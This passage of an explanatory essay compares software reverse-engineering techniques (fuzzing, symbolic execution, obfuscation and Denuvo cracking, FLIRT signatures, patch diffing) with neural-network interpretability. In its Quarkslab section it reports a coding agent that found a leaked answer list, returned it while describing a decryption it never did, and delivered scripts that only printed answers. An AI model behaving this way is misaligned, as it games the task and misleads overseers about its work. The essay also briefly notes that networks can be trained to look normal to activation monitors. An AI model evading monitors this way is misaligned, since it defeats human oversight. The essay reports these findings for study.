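Even so, in 2008 KLEE generated tests for 89 standard Unix utilities that executed, on average, over 90% of the lines in each one. In about 89 hours, it covered more of the utilities' code than the tests their developers had written over 15 years. Across 452 programs, it found 56 serious bugs, three of which had been in the Unix utilities for more than 15 years. KLEE needs the source code, but angr can execute binaries symbolically.

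### The AI Cyber Challenge

More recent evidence comes from the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, a US military research agency. Seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of open-source code for flaws without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

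Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*, an analysis of the competition, that all seven systems ran several fuzzers in parallel. Six used language models to write scripts that produced starting inputs, and four of those six also used the models to get past conditions that had blocked a fuzzer. A language model that can read the source code can often work out how to satisfy such a condition.

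Only the winner, Team Atlanta, used symbolic execution. Its version follows the path of a real input, then uses the solver to find an input that would change one branch. The scores don't show how much this helped. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to crashes and other breakdowns. A single project that needed about a terabyte of disk space may have disabled the second- and third-place systems.

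The competition is also only indirect evidence about binaries, because the systems had source code and ready-made programs for feeding inputs to it. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, used binaries. Nobody knows how many unplanted flaws the code contained, so the 18 that the systems found are weak evidence of how many they missed.

### The same techniques applied to networks

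Interpretability researchers use close counterparts of all these techniques.

| For programs | For networks | What carries over | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a run | Recording activations | The record can be complete | It does not show which parts to ignore |
| Editing memory in a debugger | Activation patching | Changing a value tests what depends on it | Other parts may compensate, or the new state may be unnatural |
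| Forcing a branch | Steering | Behaviour appears without the input that normally triggers it | There is no single correct strength, and other features may change too |
| Fuzzing | Finding maximally activating inputs | Internal measurements guide the choice of inputs | Nothing corresponds to a crash or to new code |
| Solving for an input | Gradient search | The search works back from a desired result | Failure does not show that no such input exists |

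**Recording activations.** A forward pass depends only on the weights and the input, so researchers can repeat it almost exactly, while a program's behaviour may also depend on the time or on a remote server. But a trace of `check(1)` shows that `unlock` never ran, so an analyst explaining that run can ignore the code inside `unlock`. In most networks, by contrast, nearly every weight contributes to every run. Some newer models use only part of their weights for each token, but that part is still very large. In GPT-3, the record of a run includes over a million numbers per token, and none of them has a name.

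**Activation patching.** Suppose a language model has to continue "The keys near the cabinet" with either "is" or "are". Researchers run it on this sentence and on "The key near the cabinet", and record the activations. They then rerun the "keys" sentence, but replace the activations for one word in one layer with those from the "key" sentence. If d is the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is", the effect of the patch is

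(d before the patch − d after it) / (d before the patch − d for the "key" sentence).

If, for example, the score is 4 for "keys" and −4 for "key", and the patch lowers it from 4 to −2, the effect is 6/8, or 75%. Repeating the patch for each word and layer shows where the model stores the information that the subject is plural. Researchers have found many circuits this way.

A small effect from patching activations doesn't show that they are irrelevant, because later layers may compensate for the change, which researchers call self-repair. An ordinary program rarely compensates for an altered variable unless a programmer wrote code to do so.

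**Steering.** In a debugger, an analyst can make the program call `unlock` without knowing the right x. Similarly, researchers can add a direction v to the activations h, giving h + αv, and see how the output changes. If the strength α is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, a language model may produce nonsense. Because features overlap, adding the direction may also change other features unintentionally. In both programs and networks, the forced behaviour might be something that no real input causes.

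**Maximally activating inputs.** To find out what a neuron or feature responds to, researchers often run the network on many texts or images and look at those that activate it most. These examples can be misleading. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions image classifiers that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the people holding them. A neuron that responds to fingers could therefore have only photographs of fish among its top examples. Unlike AFL, this method usually selects from existing inputs rather than building new ones. It also has no automatic sign of success comparable to a crash, because a network produces an output for every input, even if that output is wrong.

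**Gradient search** uses the gradient to find which small changes to the input would bring the output closer to a target. Feature visualization is one example. Gradient search would fail on `check`, because the output shows no progress until x is exactly right. A network's output usually changes gradually with its input, so the method can work on networks too large for an exact solver. But it can get stuck at an input that no small change improves. It is also harder to use on text, because tokens can't change by small amounts.

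A solver can sometimes show that no suitable input exists, as Reluplex did for the small drone networks. But the number of cases to check can grow very quickly, just as the number of paths does in symbolic execution.

### Activations that the network never produces

Editing memory can put a program into a state it never reaches by itself. If an analyst changes the stock function's n from 10 to 50 while the list has only 10 records, the function reads whatever follows the list in memory and adds it to the total. The analyst learns nothing from that total about how the shop calculates its stock.

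Activation patching has the same problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose the values of two activations, plotted as a point, always lie within a circle of radius r around zero. One input produces (r, 0) and another produces (0, r). Taking the first activation from the first input and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from its centre. The same can happen with nearly any shape except a box whose sides line up with the activation axes.

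Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods on real networks, including sparse autoencoders, and all three produced activations outside the natural range. This is sometimes harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activations h by a matrix W, then adding a change v with Wv = 0 doesn't change the result, because W(h + v) = Wh. It is dangerous when unnatural activations trigger a part of the network that normally does nothing and that part happens to produce the expected answer, because researchers would then credit the wrong mechanism.

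To study how often this happens, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models. A typical pathway contained units that computed

a = max(0, u·x − b),

where x is the input to a layer and u is a direction. They set b slightly above the highest value of u·x on any of their test prompts, so the unit stayed at zero unless an experiment pushed the activations further than usual. By switching the pathways off, they could tell which experiments depended on them.

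One task was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that", and a training procedure found the direction to patch. When the hidden pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges, 81% to 100% of the successful patches found this way relied mostly on those pathways. On this task, two standard measures of the distance between patched and natural activations did worse than chance at identifying the misleading successes.

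Liu and Chen had more success with a test that keeps later neurons within their natural ranges and measures how much of the effect disappears. When they applied it to the original models, at most 0.8% of successful patches in GPT-2 and the Pythia models seemed to depend on unnatural activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on the "is" or "are" task in one setting that barred the search from using the direction known to carry the answer. The test is unreliable when a hidden pathway keeps every neuron within its usual range, so the low figures may be underestimates.

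Searches for the most effective patch therefore need more checking than simple replacements of all of a word's activations, as in the example about keys. A simple replacement at least inserts activations that the network itself produced, although they may not fit the rest of the sentence.

### Does coverage work for networks?

Fuzzers depend on code coverage, and software engineers have looked for an equivalent for networks. A system called DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage in 2017. It is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input:

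coverage = neurons above the threshold at least once / all neurons.

Neuron coverage is too easy to raise. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought it close to 100%, and its own tests found unusual behaviour that appeared only beyond that point. The analogy with code coverage also fails at a more basic level, because code that doesn't run usually can't affect the result, but a neuron below the threshold can, as *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) points out.

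That paper proposes measuring how much the neurons' activations vary, and vary together, across the tests. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that adding tests can lower such a measure. If a neuron's activations are 10 and −10 on two tests, their variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the four tests together examine more than the first two. Counting only tests that raise the score avoids this, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. In their experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%.

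Better definitions might solve these problems, but coverage also seems to be a poor guide to finding faults. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives its conclusion in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared seven coverage measures with the number of faults each test set revealed, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

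Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, found similar results in language models such as BERT and GPT-2. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise. Using coverage to guide the search produced slightly more inputs that fooled the models (the paper gives the increase as 4.56% in one place and 3.35% in another). Coverage usually rose with the variety of the tests, so it may be useful for checking that they are varied. The models are small by current standards, but larger models would have the same basic problem, since inactive neurons can matter in them too.

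Code coverage isn't a reliable measure of quality either, since a test can run a faulty line without revealing the fault. It is mainly useful for showing what testers have missed. A fuzzer might try a billion values on `check` without finding the right one, but its coverage report would show that `unlock` never ran, and an analyst could then read the condition and work out x. In a neural network, every neuron can activate during testing and the network can still respond unexpectedly to an untested phrase. Measuring coverage of features instead of neurons might reveal more such gaps, but only if researchers had already found the relevant features.

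### Inputs that nobody tries

Fuzzing and activation patching can both miss behaviour that no tested input triggers. Sharkey and colleagues hold that understanding a network includes being able to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. No number of successful patching experiments guarantees that ability. The risk of missing something is most serious when someone has deliberately chosen a rare trigger, as with a backdoor.

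Analysts can find some of the program behavior that tests miss by combining running with reading. They read the code to find conditions that no test has met, then use a solver or a debugger to see what happens when those conditions hold. Interpretability researchers can force unusual activations just as easily, but they usually have no list of unmet conditions to help them choose which activations to force.

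## How long does deliberate obfuscation hold out?

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is harder to analyse. Game publishers use it to delay piracy, and malware authors use it to delay detection. But the analyst still has the program, runs it on a computer they fully control, and can inspect or change any byte. *Empirical Studies on Adversarial Reverse Engineering with Students* (Zhang, De Sutter and colleagues, 2026) defines software protection as defending a program against someone with this much control. It even counts ordinary compilation as protection, because many vendors ship binaries specifically to keep their source code private.

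### How commercial protectors work

Protectors usually combine several techniques. Packing compresses or encrypts the program's code and adds a small routine that restores it in memory when the program starts. Disassembling the file therefore reveals little except that routine. Protectors can also encrypt text strings and have the program decrypt each one only when it is used. An analyst who searched the shop's binary for "Stock value" would then find nothing and lose the clue that explained the stock function.

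Other techniques leave the code visible but surround it with clutter. An opaque predicate is a condition that always resolves the same way, although this isn't obvious from the code:

```c
if ((x * x + x) % 2 == 0)
    total += price * quantity;
else
    total ^= 0x5A5A;           /* never runs */
```

The condition is always true, because x² + x equals x(x + 1), and one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. Protectors disguise values in a similar way. For example, `(a & x) + (a & ~x)` equals a for any x, because each bit of a is kept in exactly one of the two terms. Flattening puts all of a function's blocks inside one loop, where a changing number determines which block runs next. The control-flow graph then no longer shows the order of the blocks.

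Virtualization goes further: the protector invents a private set of instructions, translates selected functions into it and adds an interpreter to run them. The stock function's `add eax, edx` might become three bytes that only the interpreter can decode. A disassembler can show the interpreter's code, but the stock function is now data. Decompilers rely on the documented meaning of each instruction, so the analyst first has to work out what the private instructions do. The protector can generate a different set for every program.

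Denuvo, the best-known protector for PC games, uses all these ideas to stop people from removing a game's licence check. Antipov's *Почему Denuvo так сложно взломать* attributes its strength to many linked obstacles rather than a single secret technology, so an analyst who has understood one mechanism still faces hundreds of checks and false branches. When a group called RUNE removed the protection from Assassin's Creed Mirage in September 2026, the main program file shrank from 496 to 102 megabytes. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo cracking group DenuvOwO reportedly disbands* reports that RUNE took out, among other things, 34 virtualized functions, 200 of Denuvo's own virtual machine cores and 25,000 relocated functions.

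### How long Denuvo lasted

Denuvo's developers have kept updating it since 2014, and crackers have repeatedly caught up. The table mostly follows *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* from Tom's Hardware.

| Period | Time until people could play without a licence | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | About a month | First version |
| Until 2017 | About a year and a half | Updated version; the main crackers almost gave up |
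| 2017 | Often less than a day | Crackers had caught up |
| 2018–2019 | Weeks or months at first | Denuvo added a virtualization layer, VMProtect |
| 2020–2025 | Long after release, if at all | Apparently only two people were working on it |
| Early 2026 | Often hours | A new kind of bypass |

Cracking times varied widely within each period. Schneier (2017), in *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release*, called Denuvo probably the best system of its kind, even though crackers regularly broke it within a day. TechPowerUp reported that in November 2018, when the new layer was supposed to be slowing crackers down, they broke Hitman 2's protection a day after early buyers received the game.

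The best study of how survival times vary is by William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina. He examined 86 Denuvo games released on Steam, an online shop, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Many were still uncracked after 12 weeks and many others were cracked earlier, according to Ars Technica (2024), so there was no typical survival time. Volckmann estimated that a game loses about 19% of its revenue in each week that a crack is available. Heise online's *Games* gives the total loss over the first 12 weeks as 15% on average, with a median of 20%. After that, sales are so low that a crack makes almost no difference. A publisher therefore needs protection mainly for the first 12 weeks, and Denuvo often lasted that long.

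How long a program stays uncracked is a poor measure of how hard it is to understand, because it also depends on how many people try. Between 2020 and 2025, most Denuvo games stayed uncracked partly because almost nobody was trying to crack them. According to 3DTested, one developer needed six months and about 2,000 hooks (places where his own code took over from the game's) to get Hogwarts Legacy to run on other computers. Controlled experiments would give better evidence, but they are rare. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey of 571 papers on software protection, only 21 of which reported studies with human participants.

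### The bypasses of 2026

A crack changes the game's code to remove or disable the protection, while a bypass leaves the game mostly intact and supplies the protection with false information from outside. In December 2025 a collective called MKDev published a bypass for Persona 5 Royal that used a hypervisor, software that runs underneath the operating system. The hypervisor intercepts the instructions that Denuvo's code uses to check the computer and returns false results, so the licence check passes.

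TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* contrasts hypervisor bypasses with the traditional method, in which crackers could spend months reverse engineering Denuvo's protection. *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (Sobiraj, 2026) reports that a group called DenuvOwO applied the new technique to more than 60 games. Resident Evil Requiem took about an hour, and a bypass for Pragmata was circulating the day before its release in April, as DSOGaming reported. However, most versions of the bypasses required players to switch off important security features in Windows.

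By April, people could play every Denuvo game on PC without a licence, according to Spider's Web's *Największa zmora graczy pokonana. Ten DRM miał być niepokonany* (2026). Maruccia, in *Denuvo may have reached the end*, mentions a few virtual-reality games as exceptions. Both accounts rely on a list that enthusiasts maintain. Irdeto, which owns Denuvo, promised a countermeasure in March. TechSpot reported that one later game took DenuvOwO a few days to bypass instead of hours. This suggests that better protection could still delay bypasses somewhat.

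Full cracks also began to take less time. The anonymous cracker voices38 removed Denuvo from Resident Evil Requiem in under 40 days, and he claims that his tools now cut the work to about two weeks per game. *Resident Evil Requiem Denuvo Protection Fully Cracked Weeks After Release* (Ganesan, 2026) reports the two-week figure without testing it. In early September, he and another cracker released cracks for six older games within 24 hours, according to DonanımHaber's *Denuvo koruması bir kez daha aşıldı*. He evidently drew on his experience with earlier games, so the time for one crack leaves out most of the effort behind it.

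On 14 September, Denuvo sued voices38 in a US court over 26 games, listed in Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*. DenuvOwO reportedly disbanded two weeks later, but the lawsuit had less effect on voices38. *Denuvo versus voices38* (Sobiraj, 2026) reports that by late November, Reddit had refused to identify him, Steam and Discord had no useful information, and he was still releasing cracks.

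### Getting past a protection without understanding it

The people who wrote the bypasses had to know what Denuvo's code checks, but not how its virtual machines work. This is common, because most attackers aren't trying to understand the whole program. Zhang and colleagues list four possible goals, and only one is understanding the program for its own sake. The others are finding data, finding a particular function, and extracting a piece of code.

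An older example is Skype, the internet telephone program released in 2003. Its developers encrypted parts of the code and added about 300 hidden checks for changes to it. Philippe Biondi and Fabrice Desclaux described the workings of much of the program in *Silver Needle in the Skype* (2006). They did not work out one heavily obfuscated function, which produced encryption keys for Skype's messages, but made a running copy of Skype compute the keys instead. The cryptographer Sean O'Neil published code for that function in 2010. Skype's protection lasted about two and a half years if breaking it means being able to use the function, or about seven if it means being able to write the function out.

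AI agents take similar shortcuts. In 2026 the security company Quarkslab asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to recover the text hidden in a series of obfuscated programs. Most sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, and later ones used Opus 5. In one program, six encrypted strings depended on a single master key, and the program printed a string only if the user supplied its identifier. The agent had 80 minutes. At the time, recovering strings from protected code took about 45 minutes on average.

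The agent nearly always located the encrypted data and the code that decrypted it, then translated that code into Python and ran it. If the code was too tangled to translate, it ran the original instructions in an emulator. Quarkslab never saw it undo any of the obfuscation. In one session it noticed that a complicated formula, like the example with a and x above, gave the same result for every value of x, so it could compute the answer and ignore the surrounding control flow.

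Some of the agent's reports were false. Quarkslab had accidentally left the list of correct strings in one workspace. The agent found it, returned the right answers and described in detail a decryption it had never carried out. In several other sessions, it delivered a script that supposedly emulated the program but only printed the answer. The agent had done real work to find that answer in only some of these sessions, but its reports were worded equally confidently in all of them.

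The agent was also easy to mislead. It mistook checks that were part of the protection for signs of spyware, then built on this mistake, sometimes with invented evidence. In another session, it looked for code for the SH-2, a 1990s processor, because a filename contained "sh2", which stood for the second version of Quarkslab's string hider.

Quarkslab concludes that obfuscation still makes attacks require more resources. It develops such protections, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It describes the experiment as exploratory and doesn't report success rates for each kind of protection. The evidence that agents can succeed without understanding is stronger, because the transcripts show how the agents got their answers.

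### What theory says about perfect obfuscation

In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Boaz Barak and colleagues asked whether an obfuscator could make a program's code useless to an analyst. They required that an efficient algorithm that can only choose the program's inputs and observe its outputs be able to learn everything an efficient algorithm can learn from the obfuscated code.

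They proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. In outline, the proof uses two programs that contain the same two secret numbers, a and b, each chosen at random from 2¹²⁸ possibilities:

- C(x) outputs b if x = a, and 0 otherwise.
- D(Q) treats its input Q as the code of a program and runs it on a for a limited time. It outputs 1 if the result is b, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an analyst has obfuscated code for both programs, C and D. If the analyst gives D the code of C as input, D will output 1, however scrambled that code is. If someone replaced C with a program that always outputs 0, D would output 0. The analyst can therefore tell from a single run of D whether they have C or the replacement.

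Without the code, the analyst can only try inputs. C outputs 0 for every input except a, which the analyst has practically no chance of guessing, so C looks like a program that always outputs 0. D doesn't help, because the analyst has no code for C to give it and can't write a suitable program without knowing the secrets. Barak and colleagues then combined C and D into a single program that no obfuscator can fully protect.

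Programs like these are unusual, and the theorem does not rule out hiding secrets in other programs. For example, a password check can store a cryptographic hash of the password instead of the password itself, and the payload of Gauss is safe for a similar reason.

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and always give the same outputs, no efficient test should tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2020 how to achieve this, assuming that several well-studied mathematical problems are hard. Such an obfuscator could hide, for example, whether the original code for the stock function used a counter or a moving address.

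This goal is stronger than it sounds. Let O be the obfuscator, P the program, and P* the least revealing program with the same size and behavior as P. No efficient test can distinguish O(P) from O(P*). Anyone who has P* can compute O(P*), so O(P*) reveals nothing that P* doesn't. O(P) therefore reveals essentially no more than P*, even if nobody knows how to write P*. But if every version of the program reveals the secret, O(P) does too.

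Known constructions are far too slow for a game. Commercial protectors have no comparable guarantee, and theory can't predict how many weeks they will last.

### Accidental opacity

Neural networks are usually opaque as a by-product of training, which rewards accurate outputs regardless of whether anyone can read the weights. This gives interpretability researchers some advantages over crackers. They know exactly which operations the architecture performs, whereas an analyst of a virtualized function has to work this out. Denuvo's developers redesigned their protection after each round of cracks, but nobody redesigns a published network to defeat the latest interpretability method, so what researchers learn about its weights stays true.

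Networks may be harder in another respect. A protector adds obstacles to an ordinary program, which is still there to recover. RUNE removed almost four-fifths of the file for Assassin's Creed Mirage, and the game ran 15% faster on average. But superposition seems to be part of how a network computes, so researchers can't remove it in the same way and expect the network to work as well.

The quick bypasses of 2026 are also a weak precedent for interpretability, because a pirate only needs the game to run, while researchers who want to know whether a model would deceive its users need an explanation of the model itself. A network's opacity can be deliberate too, since people can train networks to look normal to monitors that read their activations.

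## Can a part identified once be recognised elsewhere?

Analysts can skip code that someone else has already explained if they can recognise it. Most programs contain a lot of such code because programmers use libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions for jobs such as printing text or opening files. In a statically linked program, the linker copies these functions into the binary. Hex-Rays' *IDA F.L.I.R.T. Technology* reports that, with one well-known compiler, a program that only prints "Hello, world!" contained 58 library functions and one of its own. The company's analysis of real programs, now quite old, found that library functions made up half of them on average.

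A stripped binary doesn't mark which functions are library code. Google Cloud gives the example of a complicated function that an analyst would have to work out if IDA didn't rename it `printf`, the standard printing function. Once it is renamed, the analyst can probably skip it.

### How FLIRT recognises library functions

IDA recognises library functions using FLIRT, which dates from 1996, according to Hex-Rays' *Unveiling IDA Pro 9.0*. Hex-Rays processes the libraries that come with a compiler and stores a signature for each function. The signature contains the function's first 32 bytes, with a mask over any that can differ between programs. Most of the masked bytes are addresses of other functions, which the linker fills in.

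Consider a small library function that finds the end of a text string. It calls `strlen`, which returns the string's length, and adds this to the address where the string begins:

```
53                push rbx         ; save the old value of rbx
48 89 FB          mov  rbx, rdi    ; copy the string's address to rbx
E8 1C 04 00 00    call strlen      ; rax = length of the string
48 01 D8          add  rax, rbx    ; rax = length + address
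5B                pop  rbx         ; restore rbx
C3                ret
```

The four bytes after E8 hold the distance to `strlen`, which depends on where the linker put the two functions. With dots in their place, the pattern is:

```
534889FBE8........4801D85BC3
```

For longer functions, FLIRT adds a checksum of the bytes from the 33rd up to the next variable byte. In one library, the functions `_chmod` and `_access` begin with the same 32 bytes, but their checksums differ. Other functions, such as `strupr` and `strlwr`, which convert text to upper and lower case, differ only in what they call. IDA can tell these apart only after it has identified the functions they call. Some library functions are identical except for their names, so the person who creates the signature file has to choose between them.

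Another version of the compiler could break the signature above without changing any instructions. Intel processors accept both 48 89 FB and 48 8B DF as encodings of `mov rbx, rdi`. If the new version uses the second encoding, the pattern stops matching at the third byte, although a disassembler would show the same six instructions. The compiler could also use a different register or inline `strlen`. Hex-Rays therefore keeps a separate signature file for each compiler, and IDA examines the program's start-up code to select the right one.

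Hex-Rays would rather leave a function unnamed than give it the wrong name. This makes sense, because a missing name slows the analyst down, but a wrong one could lead them to skip code that matters. Analysts can also make signatures from their own work. Hex-Rays' *Makesig* describes how to carry names over to a program's next version, which works if the compiler settings haven't changed too much.

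### Finding recompiled code

FLIRT can't match a function to a copy compiled for a different processor. Similarity search is more flexible because it scores how alike two functions are instead of requiring the same bytes. A researcher who knows of a flaw in a library might use similarity search to find copies of the flawed function in router software, without knowing which compiler the manufacturer used.

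In *How Machine Learning Is Solving the Binary Function Similarity Problem*, Marcelli, Graziano and colleagues (2022) compared ten approaches. They compiled seven open-source projects with several versions of two compilers, at five optimisation levels and for three processor families. To see which of these settings matter most, they varied one at a time and tested a simple method that compares raw bytes but tolerates some differences. The score in the table is the chance that the method rates two compiled versions of one function as more similar than two unrelated functions, so guessing would score 0.5.

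| What differs between the copies | Score |
|---|---|
| Compiler version | 0.99 |
| Optimisation level | 0.92 |
| Compiler | 0.85 |
| 32-bit or 64-bit code | 0.76 |
| Processor family | 0.43 |

In practice, several of these things usually differ at once. When Marcelli and colleagues varied them all and placed each correct function among 100 wrong ones, the byte method ranked the correct one first 9% of the time. The best model they reimplemented, which compares control-flow graphs, did so 45% of the time.

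Newer tools do much better. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques*, tested nine of them with 10,000 candidates per search. The 2022 winner again ranked the correct function first 45% of the time, but HermesSim, which analyses how instructions depend on each other, did so 89% of the time. A language model the researchers had adapted to read decompiled code reached 90%. Both stayed above 80% with 100,000 candidates.

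These results are for code compiled without inlining. With inlining, the two best tools scored between 75% and 78% among 100,000 candidates. Most of their failures involved pairs in which the compiler had inlined different functions into the two copies. Real searches can involve millions of candidates, so accuracy would probably be lower.

All these tests use copies of the same source code. *EXHIB* (Fan, Won and colleagues, 2026) added programs that different people had written for the same programming contest problems. HermesSim ranked the correct function first for 91% of recompiled functions and almost all functions altered by standard obfuscation tools, but for only 21% of the independently written programs. The best tool on these programs reached 34%. In one problem, contestants had to determine whether a train from station X to station Y stops at station Z. One program simulated the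 journey stop by stop, and another compared the three station numbers. HermesSim gave these two programs the lowest similarity score of any matching pair.

Separately trained networks are more like the contest programs than like recompiled libraries, because neither network contains a copy of anything in the other.

### Do separately trained networks learn the same things?

In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. Their evidence consisted of examples, such as curve detectors in the early layers of many image models. If the hypothesis is true, researchers can study small networks and apply what they learn to large ones. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argue in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that if it is false, the field should concentrate on automated methods that work directly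 on the models people use.

Chughtai and colleagues tested the hypothesis on tasks simple enough for them to work out a network's whole algorithm. One such task is addition on a clock with 113 hours, where a sum starts again from 0 when it reaches 113. Earlier work had shown that a network trained on this task turns the numbers a and b into angles and scores each possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

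where k is a whole number. The cosine is highest when c is the correct answer. There are 56 values of k that give different formulas, and all of them work. A network uses several at once and adds up the scores.

The researchers showed that the same algorithm works for any finite group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Matrices replace the angles, and the network chooses among a few basic types of matrix instead of values of k. One network trained on rearrangements used two of the six useful types, which together explained about 85% of the variation in its output scores.

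Networks of different designs consistently learned this algorithm, but training runs differed in which types of matrix the networks used, how many they used, and the order in which they learned them. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share general principles (weak universality) but not specific circuits (strong universality). Someone who had analysed one network would know what kind of thing to look for in the next, but would still have to find out which version it had learned.

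Also in 2023, Zhong and colleagues claimed that networks trained on the clock task can learn completely different circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) disputes this, reporting that the activations of the supposedly different networks have equivalent geometry. The best-known counterexample to the universality hypothesis may therefore be wrong, though the evidence comes only from a toy task.

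The first large comparisons of language models used neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found in 2024 that only a small share of neurons respond to the same things across separate training runs of GPT-2. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) notes that these shared neurons often have a clear meaning. But because of superposition, two networks could share many features but few neurons. In 2025, Lan and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder features instead and found significant agreement between models.

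### The same features in different directions

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) offers an explanation for why networks can look different and still have learned the same features. Suppose one network has activations h and represents a feature by the direction v. If another network's activations are the same except for a rotation R, it represents the feature by Rv, and the feature's strength doesn't change:

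(Rv) · (Rh) = v · h.

For example, one network might represent "plural" by the direction (1, 0) and the other by (0, 1). Using the first network's direction in the second would measure something unrelated, but rotating it by 90 degrees first would give the right direction. The paper therefore predicts that tools that work on activations will transfer between networks better than tools that work on weights, once researchers correct for the rotation.

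Its evidence comes from small models, with at most 70 million parameters. In large models, a rotation is so flexible that it could produce misleading matches. Describing a rotation in GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions takes about 75 million numbers. So researchers would have to check the alignment on texts they had not used to find it.

Recent evidence also suggests that training makes networks more alike. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) measured how far 162 image models share the dimensions of their representations. The average score was 0.196 for trained models, compared with 0.031 for a baseline that involved no training. Untrained networks also resembled each other somewhat, but they shared very different dimensions from the trained ones. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* reviews evidence that representations become more similar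 as models get larger and perform better, possibly because they reflect the structure of the same data. The low share of common neurons in GPT-2 may therefore understate how much current models have in common. However, two models with similar representations overall can still differ in the one feature a researcher cares about.

Matches also depend on the tool that finds the features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) retrained sparse autoencoders from different random starting values. In dictionaries of 512 features, 92% of the features had a match in the retrained version, compared with 87% for 4,096 features and only 55% for 32,768. These comparisons don't seem to involve retraining the network itself, so the list of features can change considerably even when the network stays the same. The larger dictionaries would be the most useful as catalogues because they describe a network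 in more detail.

### What a match tells the analyst

When FLIRT identifies `printf` in a program, the linker almost certainly copied the function from a library, so the function's documentation applies to the copy too. The match isn't proof, because FLIRT's original method usually ignores everything after the first variable byte beyond the 32nd. An attacker could therefore change the end of a long library function, and FLIRT would still give it the same name.

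Two networks have matching features only if training led them to the same result. The label on the first network's feature is a researcher's guess, not documentation, and applying it to the matching feature adds a further guess that the two features mean the same thing.

Suppose one image classifier has a feature for fish and another has a feature for the fingers holding them. If all the test photographs show anglers with their catch, both features will be active on the same pictures, and a researcher might give them the same label. A photograph of a fish in a river would activate only the first feature. A match between features is therefore a hypothesis that the researcher still needs to test.

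### Could a catalogue of features save work?

Websites such as Neuronpedia publish labelled features, but an entry usually belongs to one dictionary for one model. To reuse a label in another model, researchers would first have to find the corresponding feature there. They could then use the label to predict which new sentences should activate the feature and how changing its strength should affect the output. This would often be quicker than starting without a label, and language models could do much of the checking.

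The 92% and 55% match rates don't show how often this would succeed, because they count directions that are close to each other, and similar directions can still behave differently on unusual inputs. A better measure would be the share of old labels that still make correct predictions after retraining. For circuits, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) warns against relying on a single training run. If researchers find a circuit in a model trained on data about a disease, they shouldn't treat it as a definitive account of the disease unless it also appears in other training runs of the same model.

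Even a reliable catalogue of features would save less work than FLIRT does. FLIRT lets analysts skip library code, which is rarely what they are investigating, but a familiar feature in a network could be part of the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. For example, a model that deceives its users might do so with ordinary features for people, beliefs and questions, so recognising each feature would not reveal the deception. The researcher would still have to work out how the features are connected.

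Labels are most likely to remain correct when one network starts from the weights of another, as a fine-tuned version does, because it inherits the earlier network's parts.

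## What does comparing two versions reveal?

Two versions of a program usually share most of their code, so an analyst who wants to know what an update did can study only the changes. Security researchers call this patch diffing and use it mainly to find the flaw that a security update repairs. Vendors often withhold details of the flaw to give customers time to install the update, but anyone with both versions can look for the repair. Patch diffing can also expose a backdoor, as it did in Juniper's firewalls in 2015. Interpretability researchers hope that a similar shortcut, model diffing, will work on fine-tuned networks.

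### Matching the functions

A small change to a program can change many bytes of its binary, so comparing two versions byte by byte shows too many differences to be useful. Adding one instruction moves the code after it, which changes the distances stored in call instructions, and the compiler may also choose different registers. *Structural Comparison of Executable Objects* (Flake, 2004) therefore compares the shapes of functions. It describes each function by how many blocks its control-flow graph has, how many jumps connect them, and how many calls the function makes to other functions.

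BinDiff, a tool that Google now maintains, builds on this idea. In outline, it works as zynamics' *BinDiff Manual* describes:

1. Match functions whose bytes are identical.
2. Match functions by shape if only one function in each version has that shape.
3. For each matched pair, look at the functions they call and the functions that call them. A shape that is common in the whole program may be unique within this small group.
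4. Repeat with weaker kinds of evidence until no new matches appear.

Suppose a vendor updates a photo viewer, and the only change is one line in the function that displays captions:

```c
void show_caption(struct file *f) {
    char caption[64];
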